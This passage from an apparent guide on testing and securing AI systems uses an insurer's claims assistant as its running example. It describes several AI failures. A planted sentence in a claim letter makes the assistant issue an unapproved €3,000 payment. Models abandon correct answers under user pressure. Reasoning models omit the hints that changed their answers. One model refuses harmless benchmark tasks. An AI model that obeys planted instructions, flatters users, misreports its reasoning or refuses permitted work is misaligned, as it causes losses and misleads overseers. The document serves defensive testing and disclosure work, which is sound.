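| 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 points |

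The expected calibration error (ECE) is 6.5 percentage points. If the insurer pays automatically whenever confidence is high, the first row matters most. The average confidence in that row implies 30 wrong grades among its 600 photos, but 60 are wrong.

A model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. A grader that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help decide which photos an adjuster should check. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

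### Paired letters that differ in one detail

To test a language model for bias, testers can write two prompts that differ only in a personal attribute and compare the model's decisions. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls this perturbation testing. The method doesn't require agreed correct answers. Testers should also vary indirect cues, such as a name, a career break or a period of military service, because these can reveal an attribute the prompt doesn't state. They should test combinations of changes too, since these may cause problems that single changes don't.

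The basic measure is the decision-flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Since the assistant's answers vary even when the letters are identical, the testers also need pairs of identical letters as a baseline. They should also count the flips in each direction. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pairs flip, 45 favouring the first name and 15 the second. If the names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. A 30–30 split would have the same flip rate but show no bias towards either name.

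In one of IMDA's case studies, the firm Asenion tested a tool that scores job candidates' answers, made by the Taiwanese company Mind Interview. Asenion created synthetic candidates who gave the same answers but differed in gender and race. It then compared their scores using the US four-fifths rule, which treats a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the reference group's. In IMDA's illustration, 50 of 100 majority applicants and 30 of 100 minority applicants get jobs, a ratio of 60%.

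The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in failure rates when most people succeed. If an insurer's system approves 95% of claims from one group and 85% from another, the ratio is 89% and the system passes, although it rejects the second group's claims three times as often.

Tests with artificially simple prompts can also give false reassurance. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined language models screening job applicants. Instructions to avoid bias seemed to work with simple prompts, but when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and a limit on the number of interviews, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The insurer's paired letters should therefore go through the complete assistant, with its real system prompt and documents.

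### False answers with and without sources

If testers have an expected answer, they can break the model's reply into separate claims and check each one. Precision is the share of claims in the reply that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If the model makes five claims about an insurance policy, four are correct and the expected answer has eight, its precision is 80% and its completeness is 50%. Comparing words instead of claims works badly because "the policy covers hail" and "the policy never covers hail" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

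When there is no expected answer, testers check whether the documents the assistant retrieved support each claim, which IMDA calls grounding. A grounded claim can still be false if the document is out of date. If an answer is wrong, testers check whether the right document reached the model, because search errors and model errors need different fixes. For summaries, testers must also measure length, because a word-for-word copy of the source would be perfectly grounded and complete but no shorter.

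For example, the assurance company Resaro built such a dataset to test a Tookitaki tool that summarises money-laundering alerts for bank investigators. The dataset had 200 ordinary samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values and contradictory numbers. Resaro extracted facts from each summary and compared the names, dates and amounts with the correct ones.

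The scoring also has to distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers as the other model. Both models are now old, but the scoring problem remains. Testers of an assistant that answers questions about insurance cover should probably penalise a wrong answer much more heavily than a referral to an adjuster.

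Testers can check whether an assistant admits when it doesn't know something by removing the information it needs to answer. KnowOrNot, an open-source tool from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, builds questions from a knowledge base, then removes the relevant information one piece at a time and records whether the model still tries to answer. The insurer's testers could delete the page on hail damage and ask about hail. Even a correct answer would be a concern, because the assistant would have guessed it or recalled it from training instead of reading it in the policy.

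### Rewording and agreement with the user

An insurer's model should give the same answer to "Am I covered for hail?" and "Does my policy pay if hail dents the roof?" Testers write several versions of each question, have a person confirm that they mean the same thing, and run each version several times to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. If every version gets "yes" in nine of ten runs, wording makes no visible difference. If three versions always get "yes" and two always get "no", customers can get the answer they want by rephrasing. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so testing for consistency alone isn't enough.

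Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. To measure it, testers ask a question neutrally, then repeat it with a false claim from the user, such as "My agent told me hail is covered." They can also dispute the model's answer.

In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) disputed three chatbots' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. A test should therefore include both correct and false objections, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on false objections alone. For the insurer, the most relevant figure is the share of initially correct answers that the assistant abandons. If a false claim about cover can trigger a payment,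 an attacker needs no technical skill to exploit the assistant.

### Testing whether people catch the mistakes

The insurer relies on adjusters to catch the assistant's errors, so the testers need to check whether adjusters catch them. In a simple experiment, the testers plant wrong recommendations in some claims, then randomly assign adjusters to grade the same claims with or without the assistant's recommendations. Over-reliance is how much more often adjusters make mistakes when they see a wrong recommendation than when they see none. The testers should also count how often adjusters reject correct advice, because people who ignored the assistant completely would show no over-reliance.

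In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with business consultants. They designed one task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4.

The experiment needs to resemble normal work. In practice, adjusters may see one error among 50 correct grades, and they will soon become suspicious if half of the recommendations are wrong. Planting so few errors makes the experiment longer, but it is the only way to measure ordinary vigilance. The adjusters should also have a normal workload, so that the results reflect any approval fatigue.

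Over-reliance also belongs in a narrowly scoped test if an attacker can exploit it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as a penetration even when the manipulated output causes harm by misleading a person.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation can make an adjuster trust an answer more without accurately describing how the model reached it. For a vision model, the explanation is often a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Testers can cover the highlighted area and check whether the grade changes more than when they cover a random area of the same size. They can also scramble the model's weights and check whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods still produced similar maps after scrambling, so those maps could hardly have depended on what the model had learned.

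Language models can write a convincing reason for almost any decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning left out the hint even though it had changed the answer.

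The insurer's testers can use the same approach. If the assistant's stated reason for rejecting a claim is that the invoice had no date, they add a date and resubmit the claim. If it is still rejected in nearly every run, the missing date was at best part of the reason. They should also read the explanations from the paired letters, since IMDA points out that a decision can stay the same while the reasoning becomes stereotyped.

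### Thresholds and conflicting kinds of fairness

A flip rate of 3% or an ECE of 6.5 points counts as a failure only if it exceeds an agreed limit. As with other failure criteria, the parties should set this limit before testing. IMDA suggests a limit of zero for known cases of severe or illegal outcomes. Otherwise, the limit can be based on the performance of humans, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. GovTech's testing service Litmus requires 95% safe responses by default, but in high-stakes areas even one failure calls for an investigation.

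If the insurer tolerates wrong grades on up to 5% of photos, a measured rate of 8% is a finding, provided the confidence interval lies entirely above 5%. A rate of 4.5% with an interval reaching 6% is inconclusive. IMDA allows the threshold to change after testing for a good reason, such as a new human check later in the process. The report should then give both thresholds.

Fairness is harder to turn into a threshold, because several reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose the insurer adds a model that flags claims for a fraud investigation, and fraud is twice as common in one city as in another:

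| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The model catches the same share of fraud in both cities, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet an honest customer in City A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The arithmetic forces this result:

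share of honest claims flagged = c × (1 − r)/r × b/(1 − b)

Here c is the share of fraud caught, r is the share of flags that are correct, and b is the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent. If both cities have the same c and r but different b, the share of honest claims flagged must differ between them, unless the model never flags an honest claim. The insurer could raise the share of honest claims flagged in City B to 5% by flagging 45 of them, but then only 64% of City B's flags would be correct.

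The client therefore has to choose a definition of fairness before the test. IMDA suggests considering which error does more harm and whether a person reviews the output. If a flag delays payment for weeks, the share of honest claims flagged is probably the most important measure. The testers should also question the base rates. If investigators have always examined City A more closely, they will have found more of its fraud, and the model may look fair only when judged against their records.

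## Reporting findings and rating their severity

When a result breaks a limit agreed before the test, the testers report it as a finding. Most readers did not watch the test, so the finding needs enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the attack, a manager to decide how urgent it is, and possibly an outside company to fix the weakness. A description such as "the assistant sometimes pays too much" is too vague for these purposes.

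### What a finding contains

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list nine elements as the minimum evidence for a finding. The insurer's testers might fill them in like this for the claim letter that produced a forbidden approval in 14 of 200 runs:

| Element | Entry for the claim letter |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with a genuine policy, who can file a few claims and sees the decisions but not the system prompt, logs or weights |
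| Operational objective | A human adjuster approves anything above €1,000 per accident |
| Influence surface | The text of the claim letter, which the insurer's software copies into the assistant's prompt |
| Adversarial scenario | The customer claims €3,000 and adds a sentence instructing the assistant to treat the claim as already approved |
| Induced behaviour | The assistant calls the payment tool instead of referring the claim to an adjuster |
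| Objective violation | The dummy ledger shows a €3,000 payment without an adjuster's approval |
| Reproducibility evidence | 14 of 200 runs with the sentence (7%, 95% interval 4% to 11%) and 0 of 200 without it. Attached: the letter, model version, temperature, system prompt and dates |
| Operational impact | A loss of up to €3,000 per payment, with no exposure of customer data |
| Remediation guidance | Enforce the €1,000 limit in the payment software as well as in the system prompt |

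Because the attack uses a tool, the testers also attach the tool's permissions and a trace of each call. If an adjuster had approved the payment after reading a misleading summary, the testers would also have to record how the summary affected that decision.

The record should include how many runs the engineer should expect to need before the attack works. At a 7% success rate, an engineer who tries the letter ten times has a 48% chance of seeing no forbidden payment and may close the finding as a false alarm. The engineer would need 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

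A finding about the damage grader needs the same nine elements but different evidence. Suppose the testers use a surrogate model to alter 60 photos of lightly damaged cars, and the grader gives nine of them a higher grade than the unaltered versions (15%, interval 8% to 26%). The 60 photos have to show different cars, because rerunning one file would add no evidence. The record should include every original photo with its grade, the limit on the perturbation, and how the upload page resized and compressed the files. For a pattern printed on a bumper, it should also include the camera, distance, angle and lighting. The impact entry gives the effect of the higher grade in money.

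### Listing what nobody tested

The list of untested areas keeps readers from mistaking an untested route for a safe one.

Suppose the insurer's testers ran out of time before they could plant instructions in garage invoices. A manager who reads a finding about letters but nothing about invoices could reasonably conclude that invoices are safe, and let them trigger payments automatically. The report should therefore list invoices as untested, explain why, and estimate how long a test would take. It should do the same for routes that were tested only briefly, such as 20 attempts with one kind of attachment.

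### Scoring the letter with CVSS

A severity rating helps the client decide what to repair first. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest rating a wrong but harmless output as low, a misleading but reversible one as medium, and an unauthorised action as high. The letter is a high-severity finding on that scale.

Most security teams want a severity score that they can compare with the scores of their other vulnerabilities. The usual standard is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), or CVSS, from FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security response teams. CVSS gives scores from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

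The base score combines eleven metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, which defences they must get around, whether success depends on conditions outside their control, what privileges they need, and whether another person has to do something. The other six measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the vulnerable system and in others connected to it. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, a program that computes the scores, sorts the metric values into groups, looks up the score for that combination in a table, and subtracts a small correction if the flaw is milder than the worst case in that combination.

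For the insurer's letter, the attacker works over the internet, needs no special privileges because anyone can buy a policy, and needs no help from another person. The attack causes a high loss of integrity and no other loss. The letter works only some of the time, so success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The base score is 8.2, which is high.

Another assessor could justify a score of 8.7 by ignoring the randomness. An assessor who accounted for it but decided that a policyholder has more privileges than a stranger would arrive at 6.0, which is only medium severity.

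CVSS fits the finding poorly in other ways too. FIRST allows for attacks that need several attempts, but the metric for this has only two values, so a letter that works 7% of the time gets the same score as one that works 0.07% of the time. Assessors must also assume that the attacker already knows the flaw, so if an expert took seven hours to find a jailbreak, that effort doesn't affect the score.

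The base score is meant to describe properties that stay constant over time and across installations. A bug in code fits that description because it remains until someone changes the code. The letter, however, exploits a learned tendency that the provider might strengthen or weaken by updating the model, even if the insurer doesn't change its software.

The harm also depends on the deployment. An organisation can adjust the CVSS base score for its own environment, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assesses only the base metrics. FIRST leaves monetary losses and the number of affected customers outside CVSS and expects organisations to consider them separately.

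A severity score can convey little about a finding, as a published example shows. NVD's *CVE-2026-4399 Detail* describes a prompt injection that made a chatbot called Millie answer off-topic questions and perform unrelated tasks at its operator's expense. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scored it 8.7 because of a high loss of confidentiality, although the description mentions no customer data. That score is higher than the 8.2 for a letter that takes money from an insurer.

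The insurer should therefore also estimate the cost. If 100 claimants each sent the letter once, the insurer would expect to make about seven forbidden payments, or €21,000. The confidence interval for the success rate gives a range of roughly €12,000 to €33,000. This estimate excludes the cost of investigating the fraud, but it is a better basis for deciding how much to spend on a repair.

### AIVSS and its weaknesses

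OWASP has developed an extension for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its reasoning is that an agent's abilities amplify an ordinary flaw. For example, an agent that can read a database and send email can do more with a database flaw than a passive reporting tool can. Version 0.8 raises the CVSS score by part of its distance from 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

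F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and validated.

The insurer's assistant might score as follows:

| Factor | What raises it | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
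| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 1 | It pays small claims by itself |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | It can pay, but has few other tools |
| Language | Plain text that drives actions | 1 | A letter can trigger a payment |
| Context | Decisions based on many signals | 0.5 | It uses the letter, policy and damage grade |
| Non-determinism | Variable behaviour with weak guardrails | 1 | The same letter gets different decisions |
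| Opacity | Decisions that are hard to trace | 0.5 | Logs show the tool calls but not why it made them |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts between sessions | 0.5 | It remembers only the current claim |
| Identity | Switching between roles or accounts | 0 | It uses one fixed account |
| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | Changing its own tools or goals | 0 | It cannot do this |

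F is 5, and the testers have a working demonstration. If the assistant's protections count as weak, the score is 8.2 + 1.8 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 9.1, which is critical. If the instruction in the system prompt counts as partial protection, the score falls to 7.5, which is high.

The factors can help in choosing a repair. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over a long conversation. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that restricting the agent's autonomy, memory or tools would help more in such cases than patching the underlying flaw.

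AIVSS is less convincing as a way to set priorities. OWASP's ten worked examples cover all four CVSS bands from low to critical, but AIVSS rates seven of them critical and the other three high. A team with ten findings like these would learn little from the AIVSS ratings about which to fix first.

AIVSS also treats randomness oddly. If the insurer's assistant were completely predictable and obeyed the letter every time, its CVSS score would rise to 8.7, but its non-determinism factor would fall to 0. The AIVSS score would be 9.2, only a tenth of a point higher, although the forbidden payment would occur 14 times as often.

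OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so a 9 is worse than an 8 but the gap between them has no fixed size. It therefore advises against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band. But the formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if the gaps had a fixed size. The lowest value of M is also a provisional judgement, which OWASP intends to revise as organisations report how well their protections work.

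Testers who use either system should publish the individual metric values with the score, so that readers can see which judgements produced it. They should also report the success rate and the estimated loss alongside the score.

### Who needs to know outside the organisation

The report should assign each repair to someone who can carry it out. The insurer can fix the payment limit itself, but only the provider can retrain the model. If the insurer had bought its claims software from a vendor, the vendor might have to change how the software checks payments.

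A CVE identifier is a public reference number for a particular flaw in a particular product. It is most useful when other organisations run the product and need to know whether to update it. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, where an attacker could use prompt injection to read private project discussions. The entry lists the affected and fixed versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61439* (2026) covers a prompt-injection filter in PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents. Until version 4.6.78, the filter's default was to block only threats it rated critical and merely log those it rated high.

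Flaws in hosted services can receive CVE identifiers too, as EchoLeak did. The insurer's finding probably doesn't need one, because nobody else runs its assistant. If 40 insurers used the same claims software, the vendor should request an identifier. CVE identifiers are a poor fit for a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, because no single version is at fault and there may be no complete fix.

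AI flaws are still classified inconsistently. A separate scheme, the Common Weakness Enumeration, assigns codes to types of weakness, including one for prompts that software builds without properly neutralising outside text. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* notes that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections may need a different code. Millie's record uses an older code for command injection. Counting prompt injections by searching for a single code will therefore miss some.

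### Telling several providers without telling attackers

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so reporting one to a single provider leaves the others exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors. The person who discovers the flaw usually has to contact each company separately.

In coordinated disclosure, the discoverer reports a flaw privately and agrees with those affected on when to publish it. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact several companies and arrange a common date, because if one company announced its fix early, attackers could try the same method on the others. A fixed deadline is harder to set for a jailbreak than for a software bug, since retraining a model may take months and still leave similar prompts that work.

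Until then, the public version of a report can give the type of attack, the affected products, the success rate and the consequences. It should leave out working prompts, backdoor triggers, optimised images and any dangerous instructions or personal data that the model produced. The people making the repair need the complete attack but rarely all of its harmful output. Without the withheld details, other organisations can't check whether the attack works on their own systems, so sharing the full record with a few vetted testers is a reasonable compromise.

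Child sexual abuse material needs separate treatment, because possessing it or submitting it as evidence may itself be a crime. Testers should get legal advice before running any test that might produce it, and should report it only to the proper authorities.

### FLARE-AI and the existing reporting forms

Longpre and a different group of colleagues had set out a broader plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers. They wanted providers to accept reports about all kinds of flaws under a safe harbour, and shared infrastructure to deliver reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that infrastructure.

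Its developers first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. The systems required between 4 and 20 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not for details such as its version or whether the reporter had used it through a website or another company's product. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Researchers also said they often didn't know these systems existed.

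The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a new form. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, they receive guidance on the proper authorities instead of making a normal submission. Otherwise, their answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

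The result is a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default. For the insurer's letter, the form would record an exploitable flaw that has caused no harm.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. Sending a report to many recipients lets more people know about an unfixed flaw, so reports should go only to recipients who can help.

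### Comparing providers' programmes

Unlike a plain vulnerability disclosure programme, a bug bounty pays for valid reports. The FLARE-AI survey compared the channels of three large AI developers:

| | Anthropic (HackerOne) | Google (AI programme) | OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI (content form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Safety incidents |
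| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required fields | 5 | 8–9 | 4 | 6–9 |
| Coordination with other organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Route to public disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A short form is easier to complete but may lead to more follow-up questions. Of the four forms, only Google's asks whether the reporter has published the flaw or intends to, which helps the recipient judge how quickly to act.

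A programme's scope probably matters more to a tester than the length of its form. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Rewards also depend on scope. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and in March 2025 OpenAI announced a maximum of $100,000 for exceptional security flaws. The insurer's finding doesn't fit neatly into any of these programmes, because the model followed planted text but the loss came from the insurer's own payment tool. The insurer's testers should ask the provider whether the finding is in scope before submitting it.

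### When a finding becomes an incident

A finding shows that harm could occur, whereas an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. The letter produced payments only in a dummy ledger, so the result is a finding but not an incident. If the testers had accidentally used the live payment tool, it would have been both.

The distinction affects legal duties. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027. These laws concern severe events involving the most capable models, so they would not cover a €3,000 payment by an insurer. An insurer in the EU must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, but one such payment probably would not qualify. Reporting through FLARE-AI does not fulfil any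 of these duties, because its reports are not formatted for regulators.

The finding gives the insurer a reason to search its real records for payments above €1,000 made without an adjuster's approval. If it finds any, it has to investigate them as possible incidents and establish when they began, how many customers were involved and whether any reporting deadline applies.

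## Fixing weaknesses and testing the fixes

A programmer who finds an SQL injection flaw can usually remove it for good. The flaw arises when a program pastes a customer's text into a database command, and the programmer repairs it by setting the command's structure before the text goes in. The claim letter that got €3,000 out of the insurer's assistant also exploits a mixture of instructions and data, but no equivalent repair exists. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a database language has a grammar that lets software separate commands from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

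The weakness also can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, because the weights that make the assistant follow the instructions in the letter also produce its useful answers. Retraining can make it less likely to follow such instructions, but only the provider can retrain the model, and doing so may change how the assistant treats honest customers. Most fixes therefore make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage, but leave some of the weakness in place.

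### Four places to act

Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort remedies by where they act: on computing resources, on what reaches the model, on the model's behaviour, or on the final outcome. The insurer could do something about the claim letter in all four places:

| Where the remedy acts | What the insurer could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Make the payment software reject requests above €1,000 per accident unless an adjuster has approved them | A false claim for €900 |
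| Inputs | Pass on only the date, amount and description from each letter, and screen them for instructions | An instruction that reads like part of the description |
| Model behaviour | Ask the provider for a more resistant model, and have a second model check each proposed payment | A letter that fools both models |
| Final outcome | Hold payments for a day while a separate program compares them with the adjusters' approvals | Harm that involves no payment, such as a leaked address |

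Changing the payment software is probably the best first step, because it is cheap and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the change works only if the software counts accidents correctly. If the assistant decides which accident a claim belongs to, a letter could cause it to record one accident as three, so the software should compare the car and the dates itself.

### What 200 clean runs prove

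Suppose the testers send the same letter 200 times after the repair and see no forbidden payment. If the letter still worked 7% of the time, a retest of this size would give that result about once in two million tries, so the repair has almost certainly made a difference. But the result is compatible with a remaining success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a hundred claimants who each sent the letter once would get one or two forbidden payments on average.

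The 200 runs also tested the repair against only one letter. If the repair is a filter that recognises the letter's key sentence, the clean result was guaranteed, and a claimant can get around the filter by rewording the sentence. If the insurer changed the payment software, the testers should also send requests just above the limit directly to that software.

The testers should also read the logs, which may show that the assistant still requests the forbidden payment in 7% of runs and that the software rejects it every time. In that case the repair works, but the assistant is as easy to fool as before, and any new tool will need its own limit. The retest should include honest claims too, such as ones for which an adjuster has approved a large payment.

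### Adversarial training for vision models

Adversarial training changes the damage grader itself. At each training step, the developer uses projected gradient descent to alter the photos so that they fool the current model, then adjusts its weights so that it labels the altered photos correctly. With ten attack steps per photo, this takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step requires computing another gradient.

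The RobustBench results show that training on altered photos can help a great deal, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A grader trained on faint changes to the whole photo may still fail when someone puts a patterned sticker on the bumper, so a retest should include both.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a better attack will fail, but randomised smoothing does if the attack makes only small changes to the input. The software makes many copies of a photo, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker can change the photo without changing that label.

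Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If an attacker changes the photo by an ℓ2 distance d, the worst that can happen is that the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The label is safe until these two are equal, which happens at the distance

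R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the probabilities are closer together, at 0.6 and 0.4, R drops to about 0.13. More noise increases R only while the model can still recognise the photo.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a photo with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread the change evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photo could change each value by less than half a step on a 0 to 255 brightness scale. The guarantee doesn't cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, so it can't rule out an attack with a sticker.

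Smoothing is also slow, because the software has to estimate the probabilities from many noisy copies of each photo. If 100 copies all get the same label, p_A is above 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which limits R to about 0.75. With 10,000 copies, R can reach 1.6. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that it labelled 49% of test photos correctly and no change within that distance could alter those labels. Smoothing might suit a system that handles a few valuable images a day, but the insurer would probably get more for its money by having adjusters check a random sample of small claims.

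### Refusal training and filters

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals over harmful answers. This doesn't make queries more expensive, but the model may start refusing harmless requests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a well-known benchmark for prompt injection. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so it may refuse less often in ordinary use.

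Refusal training would do little to protect the insurer, because asking a model to pay a claim is a normal request. Providers therefore also train models to ignore instructions in documents.

A filter is a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Many filters are themselves language models or classifiers, which an attacker can also fool, and they sometimes block harmless text. Ordinary code can be more reliable for a narrow job. The 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was application code that checked each reply before delivery. Such code works best when the developer knows exactly what must stay secret,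 such as a password. It is harder to write a rule that recognises every piece of personal data about other customers.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Progent, an open-source system, is more flexible than a simple restriction such as a fixed payment limit. It checks every tool call an agent makes against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and can update them as the task goes on.

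Narisetty and colleagues, who develop security tools for agents, tested Progent on an agent built with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Planted instructions succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The team then disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to trick the model that writes Progent's rules. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, possibly because the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the instructions.

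With the protection, the agent completed 27% of genuine tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A fixed limit in the insurer's payment software would require far less computation, because no model has to write it.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop planted text from choosing an agent's actions. It splits the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the system, explains that the interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it, so it can refuse to send private data to a stranger.

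For the insurer, the program might read the amount from the letter, look up the policy, and pay the claim or refer it to an adjuster. A hostile letter can change the amount, and therefore whether the program pays or refers the claim, but it can't add another payment. CaMeL can't verify that the damage is real, so a claimant can still lie. It also doesn't prevent a planted instruction from producing a misleading summary that an adjuster believes.

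According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its developers showed that it can leak information indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no formal proof of soundness comparable to the paper's own.

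The larger practical problem is that the privileged model has to write its program before anyone has read the documents, which is difficult when the next step depends on what they contain. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of such open-ended tasks and found that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks struggled on it. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. Claims handling is fairly predictable, so it should suit CaMeL better than general office work does.

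The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as data. But the coordinator included it in a request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

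The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps any value that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. These attacks were not designed to beat multi-CaMeL, so the separation of channels is a better reason for confidence in it than the test result.

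On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

### Reducing leaks of training data

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. It takes little compute, and it reduces memorisation because models memorise repeated text much more readily. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy. Deduplication can't protect a customer's letter that appears only once, and it may miss the same address in two differently worded letters.

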